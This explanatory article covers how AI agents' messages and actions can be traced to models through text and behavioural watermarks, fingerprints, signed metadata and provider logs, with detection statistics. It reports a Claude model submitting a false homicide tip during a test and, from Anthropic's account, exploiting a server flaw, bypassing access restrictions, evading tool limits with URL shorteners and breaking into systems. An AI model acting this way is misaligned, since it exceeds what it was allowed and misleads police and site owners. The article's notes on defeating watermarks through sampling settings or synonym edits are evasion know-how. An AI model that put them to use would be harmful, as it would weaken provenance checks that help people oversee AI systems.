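# Tracing the actions of AI agents to the model behind them: watermarks, developers' incentives and cross-border enforcement

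## What it means to trace an agent's action to a model

Tracing an AI agent's action means working out which AI model chose it and who was running the agent. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as web requests, messages and calls to other software. The model at its core usually belongs to a model family, a set of models that one developer releases under one name, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini. People who receive an agent's email or completed form, or see its activity in a server log, can't identify the model from these alone unless someone has arranged for the model's name to be included. There are several ways to identify the model, which differ in what they can prove and whose help they require. Since August 2026, European Union law has required marks on AI-generated text, although the European Commission's guidelines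 leave out most of what agents do.

### The Philadelphia tip

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia Police Department collects information on open homicide cases, received a false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, had generated during an automated test. The model wrote that it had seen "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page it was responding to and asked the police to get in touch, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), citing the company's own account, reports that the page did not contain a description of the perpetrator.

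That account is Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026. Anthropic had set Claude to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things or sending anything destructive but, in the company's words, "did not rule out form submissions".

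The police had a short, timestamped message, purportedly from a possible witness, but knew nothing of its origin until Anthropic told them on October 7. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), they searched the site's tip records only after that and found the message, which had gone to spam and never reached an investigator. Officials did not explain why it went to spam, so there is no reason to think it was filtered out because a machine had sent it.

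Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days after the event. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company found it in its own test logs. Anthropic informed the police nine days later, and they called the delay "unacceptable". Nobody in Philadelphia had traced the message, and if Anthropic had not searched, or had kept quiet, it would probably still be in the spam records as the work of an anonymous crank.

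The tip contained some prose to examine. In the same report, Anthropic also describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassing a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using URL shorteners to evade limits in its web-fetching tool. Actions like these may leave a server's owner with a log of addresses and commands that contains little or no natural language.

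### From tokens to actions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program called a sampler draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next one. Suppose that after "I recall seeing" the model gives a 60% probability to "someone", 30% to "a" and 10% to everything else. Over many runs, the sampler will pick "someone" about six times in ten.

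The finished text doesn't show whether a sampler picked a word such as "someone" or a person typed it. But whoever runs the sampler can watermark the text by slightly biasing the random draws in a pattern that only the holder of a secret key can recognise afterwards. This doesn't work when the sampler always takes the most likely token, or when only one continuation makes sense.

A developer or operator (the person or company that runs the agent) turns a text generator into an agent by wrapping it in a program that treats some of its output as commands. The program shows the model a task and an observation, such as the contents of a web page. The model produces text that amounts to "type this into the second field" or "press submit", and the program carries it out and returns the new state of the page as the next observation. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (An, Park and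 colleagues, 2026) describes this as a series of choices. At step *t* the agent observes a state and selects an action *b<sub>t</sub>* from a finite set of candidates, with a probability distribution *P<sub>t</sub>* over that set. The recorded sequence of observations and actions in one task is the agent's trajectory. Because each token is chosen partly by chance, the trajectory also depends on chance, and on another run the same model might have made up a different task for the same page.

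Outsiders rarely see a whole trajectory. A survey cited by An and colleagues found that 82.8% of 29 commercial agent platforms exposed only the final actions and hid the reasoning and intermediate tokens. The Philadelphia police had even less information, since their tip records held only one form that the agent submitted that evening.

### Four questions behind "who sent this?"

Someone tracing an agent's message may want to know whether an AI produced it, which model family it came from, which customer account the model was running under, or which person or company is responsible. Evidence that answers one of these questions often doesn't help answer the next.

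Knowing that an AI was involved can be useful even without knowing which model it was. A detective who receives a false tip from an AI agent mainly needs to know that there is no witness to look for. She could learn that from a mark shared by all developers, even if it didn't identify the model family.

A victim who knows the model family knows which developer to contact. If only Anthropic held the key to a certain watermark, finding that watermark in the tip would point to Claude and show that an AI was involved at some point. Not finding it would show very little, because the text could still have come from a person, another company's model, or an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement.

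A family-wide mark is the same for every customer, so to identify an account the developer has to consult its records or write an identifier into the mark itself. An and colleagues mention a scheme, AgentMark, that embeds identifiers of several bits in an agent's choices of action. With *k* bits a developer can tell 2<sup>*k*</sup> accounts apart, so twenty bits would cover about a million, but a longer identifier needs a longer stretch of behaviour to carry it. Even a correct account number may lead only to a reseller, a company that sells access to somebody else's model and may have thousands of customers of its own.

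An account may not identify the person behind an action, because thieves steal logins and whole departments share one account. Responsibility is also partly a matter of judgement, so logs alone can't establish it. The Philadelphia case was about as easy as such a case can be, since Anthropic had trained the model, was running the agent and had written its instructions. The police therefore addressed their demand for better safeguards to the company. If a customer's agent had sent the same message through a reseller, the customer could say that he never asked for a false tip, the reseller that it only passed requests along, and Anthropic that it had no part in the task, and all three might be telling the truth.

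Knowing the responsible party also does not always reveal the model. An operator can sign its agent's requests with its own name while switching between models from one step to the next. The signature may be enough for a victim who wants compensation, but it is much less useful to a researcher trying to learn which model invents witnesses.

### Four means of tracing

A watermark is a statistical pattern that someone places in a model's output with a secret key and later detects with the same key. The pattern can be in the choice of words or, for an agent, in the choice of actions, where it is called a behavioural watermark. An and colleagues, for instance, make certain actions slightly more likely depending on the actions just before them. Whoever controls the model's choices has to embed the watermark before anything goes wrong, and for a closed model that is naturally the developer. The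 investigator then needs a long enough sample of output and a detector, the program that tests for the watermark. The developer must therefore cooperate twice, first by embedding the watermark and later by running the detector for others or letting them run it.

A fingerprint is a trait that a model shows without anyone having embedded it, such as frequent use of certain phrases or a tendency to try tools in a certain order. The investigator compares the unknown sample with output from many known models. This doesn't require any developer's agreement, so it appeals to victims and independent researchers, and it can work on open-weight models too. But fingerprints provide weaker proof, because an operator's instructions can change a model's style, a new release can change its habits, and a model trained on the output of another company's model may pick up that model's traits.

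Signed metadata is a cryptographically signed note, attached to a file or a request, that records where it came from. The sender signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the note is genuine and that nobody has altered what it covers. A valid signature is far stronger evidence than any resemblance of style, though it shows only that the sender had access to the key. For an agent on the web, the operator has to sign, the signature has to reach the receiving site intact, and the site has to check it or at least store it. The signature is lost if the text goes through an ordinary text box, which keeps only the words, and an operator with bad intentions will not attach one.

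The provider's logs are the records that the company running a model keeps of the model's inputs and outputs. They can hold the entire trajectory, the account and the instructions, and the Philadelphia case was solved with them. Tracing through logs works only if the provider keeps the records, searches them competently and is willing to report what it finds. An outsider must first know which provider to ask. If somebody runs an open-weight model on a private machine, the developer has no log of it.

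Even a company searching its own records can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. A first scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three of them. It missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and these contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company noticed the omission in August while gathering material for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, filtering them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and having Claude review the 9.2 million that remained. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic published that result on September 9, nineteen days before it discovered the police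 tip, a less serious incident that a search for break-ins could easily miss.

### Detection as a statistical test

Watermarks and fingerprints provide statistical evidence rather than a plain yes or no. A watermark detector scores how well an output fits the watermark's pattern. Unmarked text will also fit to some extent by chance, so the detector calculates how often an unmarked output would score at least as high. This frequency is the p-value. Whoever runs the detector sets a score threshold in advance and reports a mark only when an output passes it. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked outputs that pass.

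The Philadelphia tip was thirty-odd words long, or perhaps 40 tokens. A simple watermark might use a key to select half of the possible tokens at each position and make the model favour them. In unmarked text, about 20 of the 40 tokens would be in the favoured half by chance. If the tokens behave like independent coin tosses, a detector with a threshold of 28 favoured tokens will wrongly flag about 0.8% of unmarked messages. Getting that rate below one in a million requires a threshold of 35. A weakly watermarked message would often have fewer than 35 favoured tokens, so the detector would miss it.

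With a false-alarm rate of one per cent, a detector applied to 10,000 genuine tips to a homicide unit would label about a hundred real informants as machines, and each could be a lost witness. Longer texts ease the trade-off between false alarms and misses because each token adds evidence, but an agent that fills in forms may never produce a longer text.

Signatures and logs go wrong in other ways, through stolen keys, missing records or searches in the wrong place. The table shows how all four means apply to the tip of July 18.

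| Means | What had to be in place | What it could have shown | What it would have left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Anthropic marks Haiku 4.5's text and gives the police access to a detector | That the message probably came from a Claude model, on thin evidence because it is so short | The account and the person; a negative result would not rule out an AI |
| Fingerprint | Somebody holds comparison samples from many models and has a reason to examine this message | At best a hint that a machine wrote it, with a guess at the family | Almost everything, since a human tipster might use the same stock phrases |
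| Signed metadata | Anthropic's agent signs its web requests, and the police site checks and stores the signatures | On the night itself, that the request came from Anthropic's test system | The exact model, unless the signed note names it, and the reason for the message |
| Provider's logs | Anthropic keeps the transcripts, searches them and reports the result | The model, the instructions and the course of the run; Anthropic found the tip this way, 72 days late | How to divide responsibility; the police could not have begun the search themselves |

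## Watermarking the text a model writes

A sampler uses random numbers to choose tokens, and normally nobody keeps them. A text watermark replaces them with numbers that look just as random but that the holder of a secret key can recompute. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of a die. The players notice no difference, but someone who knows pi and has a record of the moves can check whether they match the digits.

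### From the key to the word and back

At each position, the software feeds the secret key and the last few tokens into a hash function, which turns any input into a number that nobody can predict without the whole input. This number seeds a pseudorandom generator, which always produces the same random-looking sequence from the same seed. The generator gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and these scores influence which token the sampler draws. The window of preceding tokens then moves forward by one, so the next position gets a new seed.

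The seed depends on the preceding tokens, so "overcast" may score high in one sentence and "grey" in the next, and a reader won't notice the same words being favoured throughout. A copied paragraph is also enough for a test, because it includes the preceding tokens that each seed depends on.

The detector runs the same calculation on finished text. It splits the text into tokens, recomputes the seed at each position and looks up the score of the token there. A person who typed the text didn't know the scores, so their tokens will score about average. Tokens from a watermarking sampler consistently score slightly above average. The detector needs the key and the text but not the model.

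All the designs below follow this scheme. They differ in how the scores influence the draw, and some shift the model's probabilities.

### Aaronson's race between tokens

Anthropic traces its own method to a proposal that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson made in 2022. In Aaronson's design the scores settle the draw completely. The generator gives each candidate token *w* a number *U<sub>w</sub>* between 0 and 1, and the sampler takes the token with the largest value of

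*U<sub>w</sub>*<sup>1/*P<sub>w</sub>*</sup>

where *P<sub>w</sub>* is the probability that the model gives to *w*. Suppose, as before, that after "I recall seeing" the model gives 60% to "someone" and 30% to "a". If the key produces 0.40 for "someone" and 0.80 for "a", the two values are 0.40<sup>1/0.6</sup> ≈ 0.22 and 0.80<sup>1/0.3</sup> ≈ 0.48. The sampler writes "a", provided no other token does better.

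An unlikely token needs a very high number to win, and the exponent preserves the model's probabilities exactly. The quantity −ln(*U<sub>w</sub>*)/*P<sub>w</sub>* behaves like the time until an alarm clock rings, if the clock rings at an average rate of *P<sub>w</sub>* per minute. The token with the largest *U<sub>w</sub>*<sup>1/*P<sub>w</sub>*</sup> is the one whose clock rings first. When several clocks run side by side, the chance that a particular one rings first is its share of the total rate. That share is *P<sub>w</sub>*, because the probabilities sum to 1, so "someone" still wins six times in ten over many seeds.

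The detector adds up −ln(1 − *U*) over the tokens in the text. In text written without the key, each term averages 1, with a standard deviation of 1. In marked text the average is higher because the sampler tends to pick tokens with *U* near 1 (the "a" in the example contributes 1.6). When the model gives two tokens a probability of one half each, the average term is 1.5.

A side effect of this design is that the same prompt tends to produce the same answer, because the choice of each token is no longer random once the key and the preceding tokens are fixed. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes this as a loss of diversity across responses that leaves the distribution of any single response unchanged. Developers can reduce this loss by varying the seed.

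### Green lists

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, published a blunter design in 2023. The seed splits the vocabulary at random into a green list, which contains a share *γ* of all tokens, and a red list with the rest. Before the draw, the software adds a constant *δ* to the model's raw score for every green token. If *G* is the total probability that the model had given to green tokens, the new probabilities are

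*P′<sub>w</sub>* = *P<sub>w</sub>e<sup>δ</sup>* / (*Ge<sup>δ</sup>* + 1 − *G*) for a green token, and

*P′<sub>w</sub>* = *P<sub>w</sub>* / (*Ge<sup>δ</sup>* + 1 − *G*) for a red one.

With *δ* = 2, an even choice between a green and a red token becomes 88 to 12 in favor of green. A red token with a 99% probability still has a 93% probability even if all the alternatives are green, so the watermark rarely forces a wrong word where only one word fits.

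This design changes the model's average output. Suppose the model gives one token a 60% probability and another 40%, and each is on the green list half the time. Averaged over all possible lists, the probabilities become about 57% and 43%. The likelier token's probability rises less when it is green than it falls when it is red, so over many lists the text includes slightly more of the model's less likely choices.

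The detector counts green tokens. Among *T* tokens of unmarked text it expects *γT*, and it measures how far the actual count *g* lies above that in standard deviations:

*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

If half the vocabulary is green at each position, an unmarked email of 200 tokens (about 150 words) should contain about 100 green tokens. If the detector finds 130, then *z* = (130 − 100)/√50 ≈ 4.2. An unmarked text of this length would contain 130 or more green tokens about once in 75,000 times, assuming that the tokens behave like independent coin tosses. Repeated phrases break this assumption because the same window always produces the same green list, so a well-designed detector counts each repeated phrase only once.

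If the share of green tokens stays at 65%, *z* grows with the square root of the text's length. The Philadelphia tip, at 40 tokens, would contain 26 green ones and reach *z* ≈ 1.9. Roughly 4% of unmarked messages of that length would score at least that high, so the evidence would be much too weak to accuse anyone. At 800 tokens, *z* would be about 8.5.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024. Its sampler draws several tokens from the model's own distribution and picks one by tournament. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* gives the steps. For a tournament of *m* rounds, the seed assigns every token *m* random bits, *g*<sub>1</sub> to *g<sub>m</sub>*. The sampler draws 2<sup>*m*</sup> candidates, with repeats, and pairs them up. In round one, the candidate with the higher *g*<sub>1</sub> wins each pair, and a coin toss breaks ties.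 The sampler then pairs the winners and compares their *g*<sub>2</sub> values, and so on until one token is left.

An example from Raschka (2026), a set of slides on Claude's watermark, has three rounds. After "The weather today is cold and", the model gives these probabilities, and the seed gives these bits:

| Token | Model's probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.50 | 1, 0, 1 |
| overcast | 0.30 | 0, 1, 0 |
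| gloomy | 0.15 | 0, 0, 1 |
| cloudy | 0.05 | 1, 0, 0 |

Three rounds need eight candidates. Suppose the sampler draws the pairs grey–overcast, overcast–overcast, grey–gloomy and grey–overcast. On the first bit, "grey" wins three pairs and "overcast" wins the pair in which both candidates are "overcast". On the second bit, "overcast" beats "grey" in one semi-final, and both candidates in the other are "grey". On the third bit, "grey" beats "overcast" in the final, so the model writes "grey".

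A short formula gives the effect of one round on the probabilities:

*P′*(*w*) = *P*(*w*) · (1 + *g*(*w*) − *G*)

Here *G* is the combined probability of all tokens whose bit is 1 in that round. Applying the formula three times to the table raises "grey" from 50% to about 82% and lowers "overcast" from 30% to about 8%. A different sentence would give a different seed, and "overcast" might then be the most likely word. Each bit is 1 half the time, so *g*(*w*) and *G* both average one half and cancel, and the probability of "grey" still averages 50% across seeds. A real system can compute these probabilities directly, without drawing a huge number of candidates.

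The cancellation requires two candidates in each match. With three or more, the tournament favours high bits more strongly, which strengthens the signal but shifts the average distribution, much as a green list does. Google's method therefore has an unbiased and a biased version.

The detector averages the bits of the tokens it finds over all positions and rounds:

*S* = (1/*mT*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> Σ<sub>*ℓ*</sub> *g<sub>ℓ</sub>*(*x<sub>t</sub>*)

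where *x<sub>t</sub>* is the token at position *t*. Unmarked text gives about one half. With 30 rounds and 200 tokens the average covers 6,000 bits, and chance alone will usually keep it within 0.013 of one half. In the example "grey" contributes two ones out of three.

### Forced words, code and short passages

All these methods need the model to have a real choice. Entropy measures, in bits, how much choice there is at a step:

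*H* = −Σ<sub>*w*</sub> *P<sub>w</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *P<sub>w</sub>*

The four weather words give 1.65 bits. An even choice between two tokens gives one bit, and a 99% to 1% split gives only 0.08. A fully forced word gives none. Anthropic's example is the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where only one word is right after "Principia", so the watermark has nothing to act on.

Aaronson's detector needs far more text when the model's choices are predictable. If every token is an even choice between two options, each adds 0.5 to the expected surplus, and 64 tokens put the average marked text four standard deviations above the unmarked level. If every token is a 99-to-1 choice, each adds less than 0.05, and reaching the same level takes nearly 7,000 tokens. Real text contains both kinds of choice, and most of the evidence comes from the minority of positions where the model could easily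 have written something else.

Computer code consists largely of forced tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a standard loop, "for(i=0;i<n;i++)", whose first few characters nearly determine the rest, whether a person or a model writes it. In *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) call coding a particularly hard case and present two watermarks designed for such low-entropy text. When Nemecek and colleagues ran the open-source SynthID-Text software on two open-weight models, the detector did barely better than chance on code. Variable names and comments leave a model more choice, and Anthropic says its mark can appear in comments, but a short script contains few of either.

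Proofreading has the same effect as forcing. If Claude corrects only the punctuation in a person's letter, the watermark can affect only those few corrections. A translation by Claude carries the watermark throughout because Claude chooses every word.

### What the companies have switched on

Google was the first to watermark the text its models write. Nemecek and colleagues report that it added SynthID-Text to its Gemini consumer products in 2024 and ran a live comparison on nearly twenty million responses. According to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, Google now uses SynthID to mark most of the text its AI generates.

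Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text. The company says the watermark changes only the source of the randomness, which fits the unbiased version with two candidates per match. Nobody outside the company can check this, because Anthropic has not published the strength of the watermark or the entropy below which the software switches it off. Watermarking happens while the model generates text and, as Raschka points out, requires no retraining, so a developer can add it to models already in use.

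Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models whose text carries a watermark, from Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to Opus 3 and Haiku 4.5. The watermark covers the company's apps, its coding agent Claude Code and its API, which operators use to build their own agents. It also covers supported models that customers reach through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

Six of the 19 models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and Opus 3) may not reliably watermark their text if the operator changes one of three sampling settings. "Temperature" flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the random draw, while "top_k" and "top_p" restrict the draw to the most likely tokens. People who build agents routinely adjust these settings, often to make an agent more predictable. A temperature of zero removes both the random draw and the watermark, so an operator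 could send unmarked text from Haiku 4.5 without meaning to.

Haiku 4.5 was also the model behind the Philadelphia tip. In early November, the same Anthropic page still showed no text watermark for the model, so the July 18 tip almost certainly carried none. Haiku 4.5 would now watermark such a tip at default settings.

OpenAI followed on October 5. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology "with significant limitations" and sets out a phased introduction. According to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026), ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex would start marking eligible users' text in the EU within weeks, while API customers anywhere could turn the mark on for certain models. Many operators run their agents through the API, where the mark is off by default, so the text of such an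 agent is marked only if its operator chooses it. Newer Claude models mark their text automatically.

The textGrain method is designed to avoid the repetitiveness of Aaronson's design. Its first author, Xiang Li, explained the principle to 樊 (2026) in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, an interview for the newspaper China Science Daily. In a simplified version, if the model is equally likely to write "warm" or "cold", half of all keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over the keys, the choice remains even, and under any one key the model can still write either word. Each key reduces the entropy of the choice from one bit to 0.88 bits, or by about 12%.

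OpenAI controls that percentage. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) sets out the full rule. The key sorts the vocabulary into blocks, gives each block a random score in each of several columns, and selects one column. The sampler then favours blocks with high scores in that column as strongly as two limits allow. The blocks' probabilities, averaged over the columns, must match the model's own, and the key may use at most a fraction *β* of the entropy *H*. If *β* is zero, there is no mark. The detector adds up logarithmic scores much as Aaronson's does.

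The remaining randomness makes textGrain's mark harder to detect, and the effect is likely to be greatest for agents that write predictable text. Let *Δ* be the probability that the model writes something other than its most likely token. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee's results imply that, with the best possible detector, the length of text needed to find Aaronson's mark grows like 1/*Δ*, while for textGrain it grows like 1/*Δ*². If the model is 98% sure of every token, those lengths are on the order of 50 and 2,500 tokens, ignoring constant factors. The result assumes a fixed number of columns. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also construct a toy watermark that uses the same amount of entropy and remains detectable where textGrain does not, so the weakness comes from textGrain's construction and a later version might avoid it.

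OpenAI has published detection rates, which Rijo and 樊 report. The company set its detector to a target false positive rate of 1%.

| Text | Share of marked passages detected |
|---|---|
| Psychology, 200 tokens | about 80% |
| Psychology, 400 tokens | about 95% |
| Editing test, 400 tokens, unedited | 92% |
| Same test, 10% of words replaced with synonyms | 66% |
| Same test, 25% of words replaced with synonyms | 17% |

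Rates for mathematics were "substantially lower", as the entropy argument predicts. Rates fall steeply in the last two rows partly because each seed depends on a window of preceding tokens, so changing one word can also spoil the seeds of the words after it. The 17% applies to passages of 400 tokens, and shorter ones would presumably do worse. Li told 樊 that the mark's practical use for now is against people who copy and paste AI text unchanged. He also warned that settings tuned on English do not carry over to Chinese, which has a different vocabulary and statistics.

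There are no comparable figures for the Claude and Gemini watermarks. In September, Nemecek and colleagues found no company that had published how it calibrates the detector for a watermark in use. The closest thing to a comparison comes from a French competitor, Mistral. Its *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on December 2, describes a variant of Aaronson's design that secretly picks one of several sets of keys for each request, so that repeated prompts get varied answers again. Mistral reports that its detector found 91% to 95% of marked 256-token responses at a target false positive rate of 0.1%, ten times stricter than OpenAI's. In the same tests, it did better than SynthID-Text, textGrain and *TextSeal2* (2026), another unbiased design, at an equal loss of variety. Mistral ran these tests itself, mainly on its own model's output, so they are better evidence of what such watermarks can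 achieve than of how the deployed ones rank.

In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word and Microsoft's other office programs, the watermark comes from whichever AI model wrote the text, and checking it requires that model provider's own detector (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft adds metadata to the files: a signed credential on documents that Copilot creates, and an identifier that remains in an Office file as people edit it. Copying a paragraph into an email keeps the watermark but loses this metadata. A tracer who found the watermark would identify the model's developer but might never learn that Copilot was involved.

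### Which of an agent's outputs can carry the mark

When an agent sends an email through a tool, the model writes it as ordinary output, in a structured command with fields for the address, subject and body. The tool's specification dictates the field names and brackets, and the task usually dictates the address, so these parts carry almost no watermark signal. In the body, the model can have as much choice of words as in any other prose. The recipient doesn't have the tokens that came just before the body in the command, so the watermark seeds for its first few words can't be recomputed, but the rest of the message can be tested. The same is true of forum posts, reviews, support tickets and free-text boxes in web forms, while fields for names and dates can't be usefully tested.

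A tracer can also pool messages. Suppose one account posts ten different comments of 40 tokens, each with 26 green tokens. No single comment is strong evidence, but together they contain 260 green tokens out of 400, and *z* rises from 1.9 to 6. Pooling works only if the comments come from the same model family, and near-identical comments add little because a repeated phrase counts only once. A spam campaign is therefore much easier to attribute than a single false tip.

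None of this identifies the operator. Anthropic says that neither its watermark nor its key contains anything about the user, and OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds the company's mark. A developer could assign every customer a different key and check which one matches a text, and Nemecek and colleagues note that outsiders couldn't tell this from a system with a single key. But identifying customers this way would require much longer texts, because a detector with a 1% false positive rate, run with a million customers' keys, would produce about ten thousand false matches for every message.

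A text watermark can't be used to trace an agent's clicks. When an agent decides to open a link, the model may write something like "click 14", and the software around it sends a request to the website, whose server records an address and a time. The watermark may have influenced the choice of "14", but the website never receives that token, and its owner can't see the preceding tokens that determined the seed. Most other tool calls pose the same problem. A file path, a database query or a one-line system command consists mostly of forced tokens, and there is seldom enough of this text in one place for a test. The agent's written reasoning between steps is usually much longer and could carry a strong watermark, but it normally stays with the operator and the company running the model, who can already identify the model from their logs.

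## Watermarking the actions an agent takes

A text watermark doesn't survive when the software around a model reduces its output to a click or a tool call. *AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes "Alice bookmarked a post with the tag #TravelInspiration". The platform records only the bookmark and the tag.

Even if the agent's text were available, the decision itself would carry no watermark. A text watermark biases each token separately, and the model needs many tokens to reach and write down a decision such as "buy". An and colleagues point out that this mostly changes how the model phrases a decision and has little effect on which decision it makes.

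A behavioural watermark is carried by an agent's choice of actions. Agents often have several acceptable next moves. A shopping agent looking for a kettle can open the first result, sort the list by price or search again with a narrower term, and any of these may lead to a good purchase. The watermarking software uses the secret key to choose among them. This leaves the wording of the agent's messages free to carry a text watermark. Huang and colleagues used both kinds at once on a small Llama model. The SynthID-Text detector found the text watermark in 96.6% of the outputs, and the behavioural watermark was still readable in the logs.

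Most of the experiments below use two benchmarks. ToolBench gives an agent requests to fulfil by calling real web services, usually in a handful of steps. ALFWorld is a text game set in a house, where the agent has to find an object, sometimes clean or heat it, and put it somewhere, often in about twenty steps.

### AgentMark, step by step

AgentMark first prompts the model to list a probability for every available action, so the software doesn't need access to the model's internals. An operator could therefore add the mark to a closed model without the developer's help, but the mark would then identify the operator's agent rather than the model.

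Suppose that an agent is booking a ticket and the model gives 40% to "search", 25% to "book", 15% to "pay", 12% to "check in" and 8% to "modify". The software rewrites this list as a mixture of groups in which all actions are equally likely:

| Group | Chance of using this group |
|---|---|
| search | 15% |
| search, book | 20% |
| search, book, pay | 9% |
| search, book, pay, check in | 16% |
| all five | 40% |

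If *p<sub>k</sub>* is the probability of the *k*-th most likely action, the group of the top *k* actions gets the weight *k*(*p<sub>k</sub>* − *p*<sub>*k*+1</sub>). Each group's weight is split equally among its actions, which preserves their original probabilities. For example, "search" gets all of the first group's 15%, half of the second's 20%, a third of the third's 9%, a quarter of the fourth's 16% and a fifth of the fifth's 40%, which add up to 40%.

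As in a text watermark, the secret key and the context determine a pseudorandom number, which selects the group. Here the context is the step number, the agent's current observation and its recent history. In Huang and colleagues' example, the number is 0.62, which falls in the range of the group with all five actions.

The choice within the group can now carry part of an identifier. The software assigns the five positions the codes 00, 01, 10, 110 and 111. It takes the next two bits of the identifier, 01, and scrambles them with two bits derived from the key, 11. The result is 10, the code of the third position. The software then shifts the position by an amount set by the key, here one place, and selects "check in". To anyone without the key, every action in the group looks equally likely.

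The decoder recomputes the group and the shift from the key and the logged context. It then starts from the logged action, which is the fourth, moves back one place to the third, reads 10 and unscrambles it to 01.

Because real logs have gaps, AgentMark uses each embedded bit to record whether a keyed random selection of the identifier's bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Each surviving bit gives one equation, and enough equations determine the identifier no matter which steps are missing. Surplus equations help rule out unmarked logs, whose random bits soon produce contradictions. Each surplus bit roughly halves the false positive rate. In simulations with a 128-bit identifier, 0.4% of unmarked logs passed with eight surplus bits, and none of 1,000 passed with fourteen or more.

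Huang and colleagues tested the design mainly with the model DeepSeek-Chat. The agent succeeded on 89.3% of ALFWorld's standard tasks with the watermark and 89.5% without it, and on 59.7% and 59.9% of ToolBench tasks. A cruder watermark, which made half of the actions, chosen with a key, more likely, cut success on the same ALFWorld tasks to 78.8% and made the agent take about a third more steps, because small pushes towards worse actions add up over a long task.

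AgentMark preserves the probabilities that the model lists when prompted, which may differ from the ones it would act on. Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking*, obtained action probabilities both by prompting the model for them and by reading them from its token probabilities, and the entropies of the two sets correlated at only 0.13. Listing probabilities doesn't seem to have hurt performance in Huang and colleagues' tests, where an ordinary agent that never listed them did slightly worse than both the marked agent and its unmarked counterpart. But the weak correlation means that how much of a watermark the actions can carry depends partly on how the software obtains the probabilities.

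### How much a series of choices can carry

Suppose that an agent chooses at every step among three actions with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The entropy of the choice is

*H* = −(0.5 log<sub>2</sub> 0.5 + 0.3 log<sub>2</sub> 0.3 + 0.2 log<sub>2</sub> 0.2) ≈ 1.5 bits,

so 20 steps can carry at most about 30 bits.

Naming one of 64 model families takes 6 bits, and limiting false matches to one in a million takes about 20 more. Of the some 67 million possible 26-bit messages, only 64 are valid names. An unmarked log yields a more or less random message, so the probability of its being a valid name is 64/2<sup>26</sup>, or about one in a million. A perfectly efficient watermark would need eighteen steps to carry the 26 bits.

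AgentMark is less efficient because the choice of group uses up randomness without carrying any of the identifier. With these probabilities, the groups of one, two and three actions have weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. They carry 0, 1 and an average of 1.5 bits respectively. The weighted average is 1.1 bits per step, so 26 bits would take about 24 steps.

An agent that is nearly certain of its next move leaves far less room for a watermark. If the probabilities of its possible moves are 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.22 bits per step, so 20 steps carry at most 4.4 bits. That is too few to encode the name, even without protection against errors. A perfect watermark would need at least 117 steps to carry 26 bits, and AgentMark's grouping would need about 400.

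Measured capacities lie between these two cases. With DeepSeek-Chat, Huang and colleagues embedded 1.2 to 1.3 bits per step on ALFWorld and 0.5 on ToolBench. An average ALFWorld task carried 25 to 28 bits, about enough to identify a model family. An average ToolBench task carried 4.9 bits, so a tracer would need six tasks known to come from the same agent. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the ToolBench runs were shorter and carried 2.1 bits each, so a tracer would need thirteen.

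### Patterns across successive actions

AgentMark's keys depend on the step number, so if someone deletes the third step of a log and renumbers the rest, the decoder computes wrong keys from that point on. An and colleagues designed their watermark, SeqWM, to avoid this by replacing the step number with the last three actions.

The secret key and the three previous actions determine eight random subsets of the available actions. The more subsets an action belongs to, the more the software raises its probability, and an action in all eight has its weight multiplied by about 7.4. The watermark is therefore a pattern in which actions tend to follow others. For each action in the log, the detector uses the key and the three actions before it to count how many subsets contain it. It then repeats the count with 1,000 random keys. If the count is higher with the true key than with nearly all of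 the random ones, the log is probably marked. This comparison gives a valid p-value even though successive actions depend on one another.

Deleting one action affects at most four positions, those whose window includes it. An earlier design, Agent Guide, seeds each step by its number, so its detector loses the signal after the first gap. If 5% of the steps are missing, only about 20 steps are usable on average, however long the log is.

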